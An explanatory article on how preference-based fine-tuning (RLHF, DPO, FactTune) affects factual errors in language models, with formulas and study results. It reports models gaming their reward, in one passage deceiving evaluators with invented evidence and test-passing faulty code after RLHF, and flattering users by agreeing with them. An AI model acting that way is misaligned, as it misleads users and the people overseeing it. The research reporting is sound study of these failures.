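# Preference-based fine-tuning for factual accuracy and user tolerance of rare errors

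## What are preference-based fine-tuning and factual error?

Preference-based fine-tuning trains a language model, a program that generates text, on judgments about which of two answers to the same prompt is better. Developers use it late in building an assistant such as ChatGPT, mostly to make answers more helpful and pleasant to read. They can also use it to make answers more accurate by marking the more truthful answer as the better one.

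A factual error is a false statement that a model presents as fact. It is popularly called a "hallucination", which Merriam-Webster, quoted in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), defines as "a plausible but false or misleading response" from an AI algorithm. These errors are harmful because they are plausible. In one case from the same paper, lawyers were fined $5,000 for submitting research that cited invented court cases they had believed were real.

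### From raw text to an assistant

The first stage is pretraining, in which developers train the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a huge body of text, mostly from the web. This produces a base model, which continues text and does little else. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, which has also gone through the later training stages, answered in two sentences.

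A model gets most of its knowledge, and many of its mistakes, from pretraining. The training text "inevitably contains errors and half-truths" (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). Learning to predict text also differs from learning to be right. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the question of where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that almost always replies "idk, probably Paris?" is almost always correct, but it predicts text terribly if the training data words the answer any other way. A model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many cities, most of them wrong, predicts the text better.

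In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to sample prompts, and developers train the model to reproduce them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports using about 13,000 prompts at this stage for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT later followed. The model learns to answer in the expected format. But it learns to imitate just one answer per prompt, token by token, so it gets no information about which answers are worse.

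The preference stage adds that information. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank four to nine of the model's answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt and one marked as better. This stage used about 33,000 prompts.

### The reward model

Contractors cannot rank every answer that a model produces during training, so developers train a second model to stand in for them. This reward model is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a new final layer, which outputs a single number r for a prompt and an answer. What ties the number to the rankings is a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, the Bradley-Terry model:

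P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores. It is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores 1 higher, and 88% if A scores 2 higher. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each choice. This penalty is 0.13 for a pair in which the model scored the preferred answer 2 higher, and 2.13 if it scored the rejected answer 2 higher.

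The resulting score is a noisy estimate of what a rater would like. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Their reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors whose rankings were in the training data, and 70% of those made by other contractors. Factual accuracy affects the score only to the extent that raters notice it and prefer it.

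### Training against the reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the reward model to change the language model itself. Its objective has two parts:

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(current model ‖ starting model)

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer that the current model generates, and E is the average over both. The KL divergence measures how far the model has drifted from where it started. It is the average, over the current model's answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer is now than it was at the start, and it is zero if nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly drift is penalized. Without the penalty, training tends to find strange answers that the reward model overrates, which is called reward hacking. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the reward model is accurate only for answers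 like those it trained on, and that the penalty also preserves variety in what the model generates.

In the exact solution to this objective, each answer's probability is its starting probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. If two answers were equally likely at the start and their rewards differ by 1, the better answer becomes 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and 7.4 times as likely when β is 0.5. An answer that the starting model almost never gives stays rare unless its reward is very high. Preference training should therefore be good at raising the probability of a correct answer that the model already gives sometimes, but poor at teaching it new facts.

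Developers approach that solution in two main ways. In on-policy reinforcement learning, the current model generates answers, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. The updated model then generates the next batch. The scorer can be a model of human preferences or a program that checks facts. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither this loop nor a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues noticed that, under the exact solution, the reward can be worked out from the change in an answer's probability. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on a fixed set of pairs, raising the preferred answer's probability relative to that of the rejected one. It is simpler and takes less computation, but the pairs may come from an older version of the model or from a different model, and they are not updated as the model changes. Lambert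 reads the published comparisons as showing that DPO performs slightly worse, and says that developers still use it widely because it is easy to run.

The three-stage recipe of 2022 has since grown. Tülu 3, from 2024, used about a million example answers and about a million preference pairs, followed by reinforcement learning on some 10,000 prompts whose answers a program could check. Lambert reports that by 2026 several developers were training a set of specialist models and then distilling their skills into one model. These recipes still use preferences, alongside a growing amount of reinforcement learning on answers that a program can mark right or wrong.

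### Claims, and how to check them

Favouring accurate answers requires a way to measure accuracy, and long answers usually mix true and false statements. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, found that even within single sentences, ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported information 40% of the time. They therefore split each answer into claims, each a single checkable statement. An answer's factual precision is the share of its claims that the evidence supports.

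In automatic checkers of this kind, a language model splits the answer into claims, a search retrieves evidence for each claim, and a language model labels each claim as supported or unsupported. Min and colleagues applied the idea to biographies, using Wikipedia as the evidence. Human annotators, who cost about $4 per biography, first measured a precision of 58% for the ChatGPT of early 2023 and 71% for Perplexity, which used a search engine. An automated version came within two percentage points of the human scores.

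Biographies are easy to fact-check because nearly every sentence states a fact, but most answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only verifiable claims, which describe a single event or state with the details needed to identify it, such as that Jensen Huang founded NVIDIA in 1993 in California. It searches Google for each claim and compares the claim with up to ten results. The results must support every part of the claim, so one wrong year is enough to fail it. An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, however. When human annotators judged 320 claims against search results, they found 55% supported, only 3% contradicted and the rest inconclusive.

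Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFastScore*, found that VeriScore needed about 60 model calls and searches, and some 100 seconds, to score one 14-sentence answer. That is slow for a measurement and far too slow for a reward that training must compute many thousands of times. They trained a small model to extract and check all the claims in one pass. It was 6.6 times as fast overall, and its scores correlated at 0.80 with VeriScore's. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the slower VeriScore, with GPT-5 performing each step.

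A model can raise its precision by saying less, so researchers also count the supported claims in an answer. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, call this count the answer's detail level. VeriScore combines it with precision. It divides the number of supported claims by K, a target typical for the kind of question, caps the result at 1, and takes the harmonic mean of that figure and precision. If K is 20, an answer with 18 supported claims out of 20 scores 0.9, while an answer with only five claims, all supported, scores 0.4 despite its perfect precision.

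A model can also abstain, which means declining to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Abstention complicates comparisons between systems. In the biography test, ChatGPT abstained on 14% of the people and the related InstructGPT on less than 1%, and Min and colleagues excluded abstentions from the precision score. Tests with short questions usually separate refusals from mistakes by sorting answers into correct, incorrect and not attempted.

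A model can abstain sensibly only if its confidence helps predict whether it is right. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Among the claims to which a well-calibrated model gives 80% confidence, about 80% are true. The model may state its confidence in words, or researchers may infer it from the model's internal probabilities or from how often it repeats the same answer when asked again. A well-calibrated model can still be inaccurate. For example, a model that reports 50% confidence in every answer and is right half the time is perfectly calibrated.

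### From claims to whole answers

Users read whole answers, and a small error rate per claim can become a large error rate per answer. If each claim is false with probability e, and errors are independent, an answer with n claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − e)^n. With a 1% error rate and 20 claims, this is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Twenty claims is realistic, since the answers in the two datasets that Rajendhran and colleagues used averaged 16 and 20 verifiable claims.

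| Error rate per claim | Answers with an error, 5 claims | 20 claims | 40 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 64% | 87% |
| 1% | 5% | 18% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |

To keep errors out of 99 in every 100 answers of 20 claims, a model could afford about one false claim in 2,000.

Real errors tend to occur in clusters. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% to 16% as the people in the biographies became more obscure. In all three systems they tested, precision was also lower towards the end of an answer, probably in part because one early mistake leads to others. At a given error rate per claim, clustering reduces the number of answers that contain an error. For example, a thousand answers of 20 claims each, with 1% of the claims false, contain 200 false claims. If the errors were independent, they would affect about 182 answers. If they came in groups of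 four, they would affect only 50, and if every claim in an affected answer were false, they would affect only ten. The same 1% rate per claim can therefore mean that anywhere from 1% to 20% of answers contain an error.

Published figures illustrate the difference between the error rate per claim and the error rate per response. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart for the GPT-5 models, gives gpt-5-thinking 4.5% incorrect claims and about seven correct claims per response. If errors were independent, close to 30% of responses would contain one. The chart reports 4.8%, but it counts only responses with a major incorrect claim. Both this narrower count and the clustering of errors within responses lower the figure, and the chart doesn't show how much each contributes. The two rates can also improve at different speeds, because an answer that goes from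 three false claims to two still contains an error. On prompts where users had flagged factual errors, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4* reports that the newer model's claims were 33% less likely to be false than those of GPT-5.2, while its full responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error.

The first question is whether training on preferences can make false claims so rare that most answers contain none. The second is how people respond to the errors that remain. They accept some, overlook others and sometimes stop trusting a system after a single one.

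## Why does ordinary preference training leave false statements in place?

Preference training can remove a false statement only if the model sometimes gives a better answer and the raters recognise it as better. For many questions, one of these conditions isn't met, and other parts of training encourage the model to guess.

### Errors that pretraining makes likely

False training text causes some errors, but Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) proved in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that a model pretrained on error-free text should still produce falsehoods. Their best-known result concerns arbitrary facts, which no pattern predicts. A model can learn spelling from patterns across millions of words, but it can't work out a person's birthday from their name. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, a base model should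 get at least about 20% of birthday facts wrong.

The link between one-off mentions and errors comes from an estimator that Alan Turing devised. In a sample from a large source, the share of items that appear exactly once estimates the chance that the next item will be new. So if a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, about a fifth of those in new text will belong to people whose birthdays were not in the training text. The new text still gives dates for these people, so a model that imitates it also gives a date, and is right about once in 365 tries.

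Written out, the bound is:

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that are one-offs, and m is the number of wrong answers each question allows, which is 364 for a birthday. With a billion examples and s at 20%, the two middle terms subtract about half a percentage point each, leaving 19% minus δ. The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the difference between the model's output and the training text in the share of statements that the model rates as probable. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model with a large δ could improve its predictions just by scaling some probabilities up or down. Kalai and colleagues also describe an algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above s, so nobody could raise the bound by much.

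The proof uses a simpler task, sorting statements into valid and invalid. Half the statements are true ones from the training distribution, and half are random false ones. The language model serves as the sorter by accepting any statement to which it gives a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues showed that the model's error rate when it generates text is at least about twice its error rate at sorting. Each false statement makes up 1/(2E) of the mixture. If the sorter accepts it, the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice its share. If the sorter rejects a true statement, the model has given that statement a probability of 1/E or less. A calibrated model gives the statements at or below this threshold about as much total probability as the training text does, and since false statements far outnumber true ones,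 nearly all of that probability goes to false ones. No sorter can tell a true birthday from a false one without having seen the true one, so the model will generate false birthdays.

The bound is uninformative for facts that the training text repeats, such as national capitals, and models rarely get those wrong. Other errors have different causes. Models often invent references to books and articles, even though most real publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suspect that neural networks store titles less reliably than databases do. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also describes ten separate trials in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" and answered 2 or 3. Models process text as tokens, which makes letters hard to count.

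More importantly for preference training, the bound applies only to base models. A system that looked up questions in a fixed database and otherwise replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but it would imitate the training text poorly, so δ would be large. Later training can move a model toward this behavior, and it does worsen calibration. On multiple-choice questions, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning and matched it less closely afterwards.

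Whether preference training reduces errors depends on what the raters prefer. If a model never saw a person's birthday in its training data, the right date is one of 365 roughly equally likely guesses, and a rater who doesn't know the date either cannot reward it. Training can then reduce errors only by making abstention more likely. Suppose that a model abstains on 1% of such questions before preference training. By the formula for the exact solution, abstention rises to 50% if its reward exceeds that of a guess by 4.6 times β. When β is 0.1, the gap is 0.46, which means that raters choose the abstention over the guess 61% of the time. If they instead choose the guess 61% of the time, abstention becomes about a hundred times rarer. When the penalty on drift is weak (small β), even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect.

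### Copying answers to questions the model can't answer

Supervised fine-tuning, which comes before any comparison of answers, can already teach a model to guess. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, made this argument in a 2023 talk reported by The Decoder, a technology news site. Suppose the fine-tuning data include a question about the genre of Star Wars, with the answer "Sci-Fi". If the model learned this fact in pretraining, the example trains it to answer from what it has learned. But if the data also include a question about the name of the Han Solo spin-off film, and the model has never encountered the answer, "Solo", that example trains it to answer confidently even when it hasn't learned the answer. The people who write the answers don't know which facts the model has learned, so they can't avoid such cases.

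The mismatch can also teach a model to withhold facts it has learned. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, restated Schulman's argument and applied it to developers who train a public model on ChatGPT's answers. Because the two models have learned different facts, the public model learns to make up answers when only ChatGPT has learned the relevant facts. It may also learn to abstain on questions that it could have answered but ChatGPT could not.

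Some commenters on Goldberg's essay were unconvinced. They argued that if fine-tuning updates all of a model's weights, the model might learn that the film is called "Solo", just as it learns facts in pretraining.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this on Google's PaLM 2-S. They asked the base model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, and each time collected its most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. If none of these 170 answers was right, they classed the fact as unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on question sets of equal size but with different shares of unknown facts, and measured its accuracy on questions whose answers were not in the fine-tuning data. A fall in accuracy therefore meant that the model had become worse at using what it learned in pretraining.

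The sceptical readers were partly right, because the model did learn the new facts. But it learned them slowly, and learning them made it less accurate. Accuracy peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. At that point, the unknown examples had caused almost no loss of accuracy. After 50 passes, the model had memorised everything. For a model trained only on unknown facts, accuracy fell from 37.5% at its peak to 25.8%. On questions that the base model had consistently answered correctly, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 55.8%.

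A linear formula described accuracy well across all mixtures and training lengths. Accuracy was 36.9%, plus 7.3 points times the share of the training set made up of known facts the model had fitted, minus 8.3 points times the share made up of unknown facts it had fitted. A smaller effect carried over to kinds of question absent from the training data. For example, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at naming a company's founder. This suggests that the model was picking up a general habit of answering without knowledge, as Schulman had predicted.

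Gekhman and colleagues also tried replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know". In a set with equal numbers of known and unknown facts, accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 43% to 62%, and more training no longer lowered it. But the model answered only 59% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 57% to about 22% of all questions, but right answers also fell, from 43% to about 36%, because the model withheld some answers it could have given.

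These results come from one model giving short answers. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found something similar when it fine-tuned models on facts about new people. The models quickly became less accurate about people they had learned about in pretraining, and they learned the new facts more slowly than they lost the old ones. Mixing old facts into the fine-tuning data only partly prevented the loss.

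Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) report in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* that a fine-tuned model answers unfamiliar questions with the kind of answer that went with unfamiliar questions in its fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, spreading the right answers evenly over A, B, C and D for familiar questions but evenly over only B and C for unfamiliar ones. As new questions became less familiar, the model's choices moved towards an even split between B and C.

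Kang and colleagues repeated the experiment with trivia. As the questions became less familiar, a model trained on the correct answer to every question gave more wrong answers, while a model trained to reply "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions abstained more often. When they instead scattered the same number of "I don't know" replies at random through the training data, the model abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

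Developers can therefore limit this problem by matching the fine-tuning data to what the model has already learned, as Gekhman and colleagues note Meta did for Llama 3. Preference data could reintroduce the problem, because the preferred answers in DPO's pairs may contain facts that the model being trained has not learned. Gekhman and colleagues raise this possibility but do not test it.

### Errors that raters miss

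Schulman and Goldberg both proposed reinforcement learning as a remedy. A model that makes up facts will usually be wrong, so its invented answers should get low scores and become rarer. Goldberg noted that if a model never produces "I don't know", the scorer can't reward that answer, so developers may have to teach the phrase by imitation first. The larger difficulty is that the scorer has to notice an error before giving it a low score.

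RLHF helps when raters notice false statements. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* credits RLHF and DPO with reducing common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, which base models pick up from the web. These errors are easier to correct because the truth is usually in the training data as well, and many raters know it. Early results for InstructGPT are consistent with this. Ouyang and colleagues reported that it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as its predecessor GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should use only information from the prompt, it made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

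Yet the preference stage may not have caused that second improvement. A reader of Goldberg's essay pointed out that the InstructGPT results also show that models with supervised fine-tuning alone made things up less often than models that had also gone through RLHF. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model. The result does not refute Schulman's argument, which is about facts a model must recall, not text in the prompt. But it counts against the idea that raters' preferences reliably discourage invention, since the raters had the source text in front of them.

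Checking is much harder when the facts are not in the prompt. According to The Decoder's report of his talk, Schulman said that raters often lack the information to verify a statement, so RLHF optimises for "what's convincing, what sounds right". He added that long answers are rarely wrong throughout but may contain one error in a hundred lines of code, and that a ranking of two answers does not show how much better or more correct the winner is. In the abstract of another talk that year, *Proxy objectives in reinforcement learning from human feedback*, Schulman (2023) described RLHF as "a chain of approximations", each of which can widen the gap between what developers want and what they get.

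Preference training can reward false statements when raters miss the errors. Suppose raters compare a confident wrong answer with a cautious right one. If they spot the error, they choose the cautious answer. If they miss it, they choose the confident one 80% of the time. The confident wrong answer then wins most comparisons if raters spot fewer than 37.5% of the errors. In that case, a reward model that can't detect the errors itself learns to score confident wrong answers higher, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind reinforces this.

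*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) examined the comparisons that developers use for preference training and found that raters were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty. Reward models shared the bias. The study also found that publicly deployed models seldom expressed doubt, even when they were wrong. When the researchers prompted the models to state their confidence, an average of 47% of the confident answers were wrong. This fits the idea that preference training discourages hedging, though pretraining and imitation could also contribute to the overconfidence.

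Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested more directly how training affects raters. They gave people three to ten minutes to judge each answer from models before and after RLHF, then compared the verdicts with the known correct answers. The tasks were programming and answering questions about long passages. RLHF made the models better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had trained them to deceive, the models after RLHF defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests evaluators ran. A wrong answer that raters accept as correct earns the same reward as a correct one, and for some questions it is easier to produce.

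Raters also like answers that repeat their own opinions. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) reports that both people and the reward models that learn from them show some bias towards answers that agree with the user over answers that are true.

Replacing people with a reward model trained on factual accuracy does not fully solve the problem, because the reward model also has gaps in its knowledge. Kang and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 7B as a reward model, using biographies and plot summaries written by GPT-3.5 and scored by the automated FActScore checker. Some of these texts contained true details that were unfamiliar to the reward model. It learned that unfamiliar details often earn high scores, and it then greatly overrated details that Llama had made up about obscure people and films.

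A second reward model was trained on text that Llama 2 7B itself had generated. When Llama writes about something unfamiliar, it is usually wrong, so this reward model learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores. Reinforcement learning against the first reward model raised the share of true facts from 47% to 53% in biographies and from 45% to 54% in plot summaries. With the second reward model, the share reached 64% in biographies and 80% in plot summaries. The two trained models stated similar numbers of true facts, so the second reward model's advantage came from leaving out false ones.

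### Tests that reward guessing

Developers choose between models, training data and methods partly by their scores on standard tests, and most of these tests favour guessing. They give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess with a 5% chance of being right earns 0.05 points on average, while "I don't know" earns none, so guessing is the better strategy however unsure the model is.

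Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten prominent benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" would probably score a 3 or 4 for being unhelpful, while a fair answer with some factual errors can score a 5 or 6.

Accuracy can be a misleading headline figure. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini (20.6% versus 16.0%) but also answered far more incorrectly (76.8% versus 20.8%). GPT-5-mini made fewer errors because it abstained on most of the questions it could not answer.

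In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tested four leading models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The shares of wrong answers in the table are calculated from the published scores, one of which subtracts a point for each wrong answer.

| Model | Right, answering normally | Right, with the consistency check | Wrong, answering normally | Wrong, with the consistency check |
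|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and a third from Claude Opus 4.5. It also lowered the accuracy of all four, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it.

The same scoring can enter training directly as a reward. Kang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on trivia and multiple-choice questions, with 2 points for a right answer and a loss of 3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also cost 3 points, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions. When abstaining cost nothing, it abstained on them. The training method was the same in both cases, so the scoring alone decided whether the model guessed. (How large the penalty for a wrong answer should be is a separate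 question.)

It is less certain how much public leaderboards affect the models people use. Kalai and colleagues argue that the effect is large, but they did not measure it. Developers can also resist the pressure. For example, OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini.

### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them largely by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The reward usually depends only on the final answer, so a false statement in the intermediate steps does not lower the reward if the final answer is correct.

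Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, compared six reasoning models with similar models that had not been trained for reasoning, using three tests of factual accuracy. They concluded that training for reasoning greatly increases hallucination. The table shows two of their comparisons, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 from elsewhere in their results, and a model they trained with their own remedy. Higher figures are better.

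| Earlier or ordinary model → reasoning model | TruthfulQA | HaluEval-QA | HalluQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 53.0% → 45.2% | 70.6% → 51.8% | 59.1% → 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct → R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 36.7% → 6.9% | 38.4% → 11.6% | 32.0% → 3.1% |
| GPT-4o → o1 | 59.0% → 62.4% | 62.6% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base → the same model with Li and Ng's method | 38.2% → 58.4% | 48.0% → 83.0% | 39.5% → 52.0% |

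The evidence for their conclusion is weaker than it looks. Four of the six reasoning models, including R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, are distilled models, which learned by copying DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, without large-scale reinforcement learning of their own. Their results may therefore have more to do with imitation. Goldberg expected invented facts when a small model copies a much larger one. The scores on HaluEval-QA are also suspiciously low. The task is to pick the correct one of two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. A score of 11.6% probably means that the model often failed to give a usable verdict.

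DeepSeek-R1 scored lower than DeepSeek-V3 on all three tests, but o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on all three. OpenAI's summary of *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also reports that GPT-5 hallucinates less than earlier models, especially when it reasons. Training for reasoning evidently comes with more factual errors in some models but not in others.

Li and Ng examined 200 HaluEval questions that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong and DeepSeek-V3 got right, and found that most of R1's errors came from incorrect reasoning steps. They explain these errors by the training reward, which is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for anything else. On a hard question, most attempts get no reward and teach the model nothing, while an occasional success causes a large update. If the model is right with probability p, the noise in the updates relative to their average size is √((1 − p)/p), which is about 10 when p is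 1%.

The model has to keep trying varied answers to find one that is rewarded, and Li and Ng argue that this variety raises the risk of false statements. Training can also get stuck, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer always earns zero, so nothing in the reward pushes it towards another answer. These arguments explain well why such training may fail to correct an error. They explain less convincingly why a model would make more errors than before, since only the point about variety applies to that.

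Li and Ng's remedy, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), scores each sentence of the reasoning as well as the final answer. An automatic checker compares each sentence with a passage of evidence and scores it 1 if the passage supports it, −1 if the passage contradicts it, and 0 otherwise. The total reward is the final answer's correctness score plus the average sentence score.

The model generates eight answers to each question. Standard training would make every token in an answer more probable if the answer's reward was above average, and less probable if it was below. FSPO reverses this for individual sentences, making false sentences in above-average answers less probable and true sentences in below-average answers more probable, so the model can learn from true sentences even when the answer's conclusion is wrong.

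Training Qwen2.5-7B-Base with FSPO on 2,000 factual questions and 8,000 mathematical problems raised its scores on all three factual tests. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning would have produced part of this gain, but FSPO also did better than the same training with a reward for the final answer alone. FSPO needs a reliable passage of evidence for each factual question, which the datasets in this experiment supplied from Wikipedia. With 8,000 factual questions instead of 2,000, factual accuracy improved less and the model became worse at mathematics.

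## How are preference pairs built to favour accurate text?

Developers can train a model for accuracy by having it answer each question several times, finding the most accurate answers, and using those as the preferred answers in DPO. This method is offline, meaning developers fix the preference data before training starts. However, some pairs make a model less accurate even though the preferred answer is the more accurate one.

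### What DPO does with a pair

Take a prompt x with a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. Rafailov and colleagues define the DPO loss, the number that training tries to make small, as the average over all pairs of:

−log sigmoid( β · log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β · log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] )

Here π(w|x) is the probability that the current model gives the preferred answer, and π₀(w|x) is the probability before training. The first logarithm measures how much more probable training has made the preferred answer, and the second does the same for the rejected answer. Each logarithm is multiplied by β, the constant that sets the strength of the drift penalty in RLHF, and the result serves as that answer's reward. The exact reward has one more term, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which would take too much computation to calculate. This term is the same for both answers, so it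 cancels in the subtraction. The sigmoid and the negative logarithm work as they do in training a reward model, so the loss is large when the predicted chance that w is preferred to l is low.

Before training, both logarithms are zero, the predicted chance of the right order is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as probable and the rejected answer a tenth as probable, the predicted chance rises to 61% and the loss falls to 0.49. Each pair affects the model in proportion to the predicted chance of the wrong order, which is 50% at the start and 39% after this change. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

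The loss depends only on the relative probability of the two answers, so it can fall even while the preferred answer becomes less probable, as long as the rejected answer's probability falls by a larger factor. The loss also doesn't measure truth. If the preferred answers are usually shorter than the rejected ones, or differ in style, the model can lower its loss by learning that difference instead of accuracy.

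### FactTune: ranking a model's own answers

In 2023, Tian and colleagues used DPO to improve factual accuracy, in a method they named FactTune. They had Llama-1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Meta, write ten short biographies of each of 288 well-known people. The model also answered questions such as "What are the common symptoms of a stroke?", with six questions for each of 150 medical conditions and six answers to each question. Because the model generates text partly at random, its responses to the same prompt contain different claims.

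Tian and colleagues next scored each answer's factual precision with the automated FActScore checker, using Wikipedia as the evidence. They compared every two answers to the same prompt, marked the one with the higher score as preferred, and dropped ties. Ten biographies per prompt make 45 pairs, for a total of up to 12,960 biography pairs. The medical answers supplied up to 13,500 more. They then fine-tuned a model on the sampled answers and trained it on the pairs with DPO. The finished model does not consult Wikipedia when it answers.

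A second version of FactTune scores claims by the model's own confidence instead of checking them against Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question, such as "When was Yo-Yo Ma born?", and Llama-1-7B answers it 20 times. If 14 answers are 1955 and six are 1953, the claim scores 0.7, the share of the most common answer. A variant uses the expected confidence, 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Under both rules, a biography that gives 1953 gets the same score as one that gives 1955, because the score depends only on the answers to the question. The method therefore teaches the model to write about things it answers questions about consistently, and relies on consistent answers usually being right.

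In the first version of their paper, from November 2023, Tian and colleagues reported that FactTune with Wikipedia scoring made fewer factual errors than Llama-2-chat, Meta's own assistant, at the same size (7 billion parameters). The share of false claims was 58% lower in biographies (10.5% versus 25.2%) and 40% lower in medical answers (21.7% versus 36.4%).

The version published in 2024 used about twice as many test cases. In that version, error rates fell from 22.6% to 12.0% on biographies and from 38.1% to 19.1% on medical questions, cuts of 47% and 50%. (The 53% given for biographies in the abstract is the share of the error rate that remained.) The table shows the average numbers of claims behind these results.

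| Llama 2 7B model | True / false claims per biography | True / false claims per medical answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 13.5 / 6.5 | 10.7 / 6.2 |
| Llama-2-chat | 21.4 / 6.3 | 9.6 / 6.7 |
| FactTune, scored against Wikipedia | 19.3 / 2.8 | 13.3 / 3.0 |
| FactTune, scored by confidence | 11.7 / 3.5 | 12.9 / 5.3 |

Training on pairs scored against Wikipedia more than halved the number of false claims the fine-tuned model made and increased the number of true ones. Human checkers confirmed the gain in a sample of answers from the Llama-1 models, rating biographies 58% accurate before FactTune and 85% after. But the average biography still contained almost three false claims.

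The comparison with Llama-2-chat also somewhat overstates the method's benefit, because Llama-2-chat is a general assistant, while the FactTune models had been fine-tuned on the tasks in the test. When Tian and colleagues applied FactTune to Llama-2-chat, its error rate fell by only 21% on biographies and 13% on medical questions. Training on one task and testing on the other reduced the error rate by only about 10% and 4%.

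### Three answers to one prompt

FactTune ranks answers by precision alone, which can reward a model for saying very little. Suppose a model gives three answers to a request for a biography:

| Answer | Supported claims | False claims | Precision | Score with detail (K = 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful long answer | 18 of 20 | 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Careless long answer | 12 of 20 | 8 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
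| Short answer | 3 of 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.26 |

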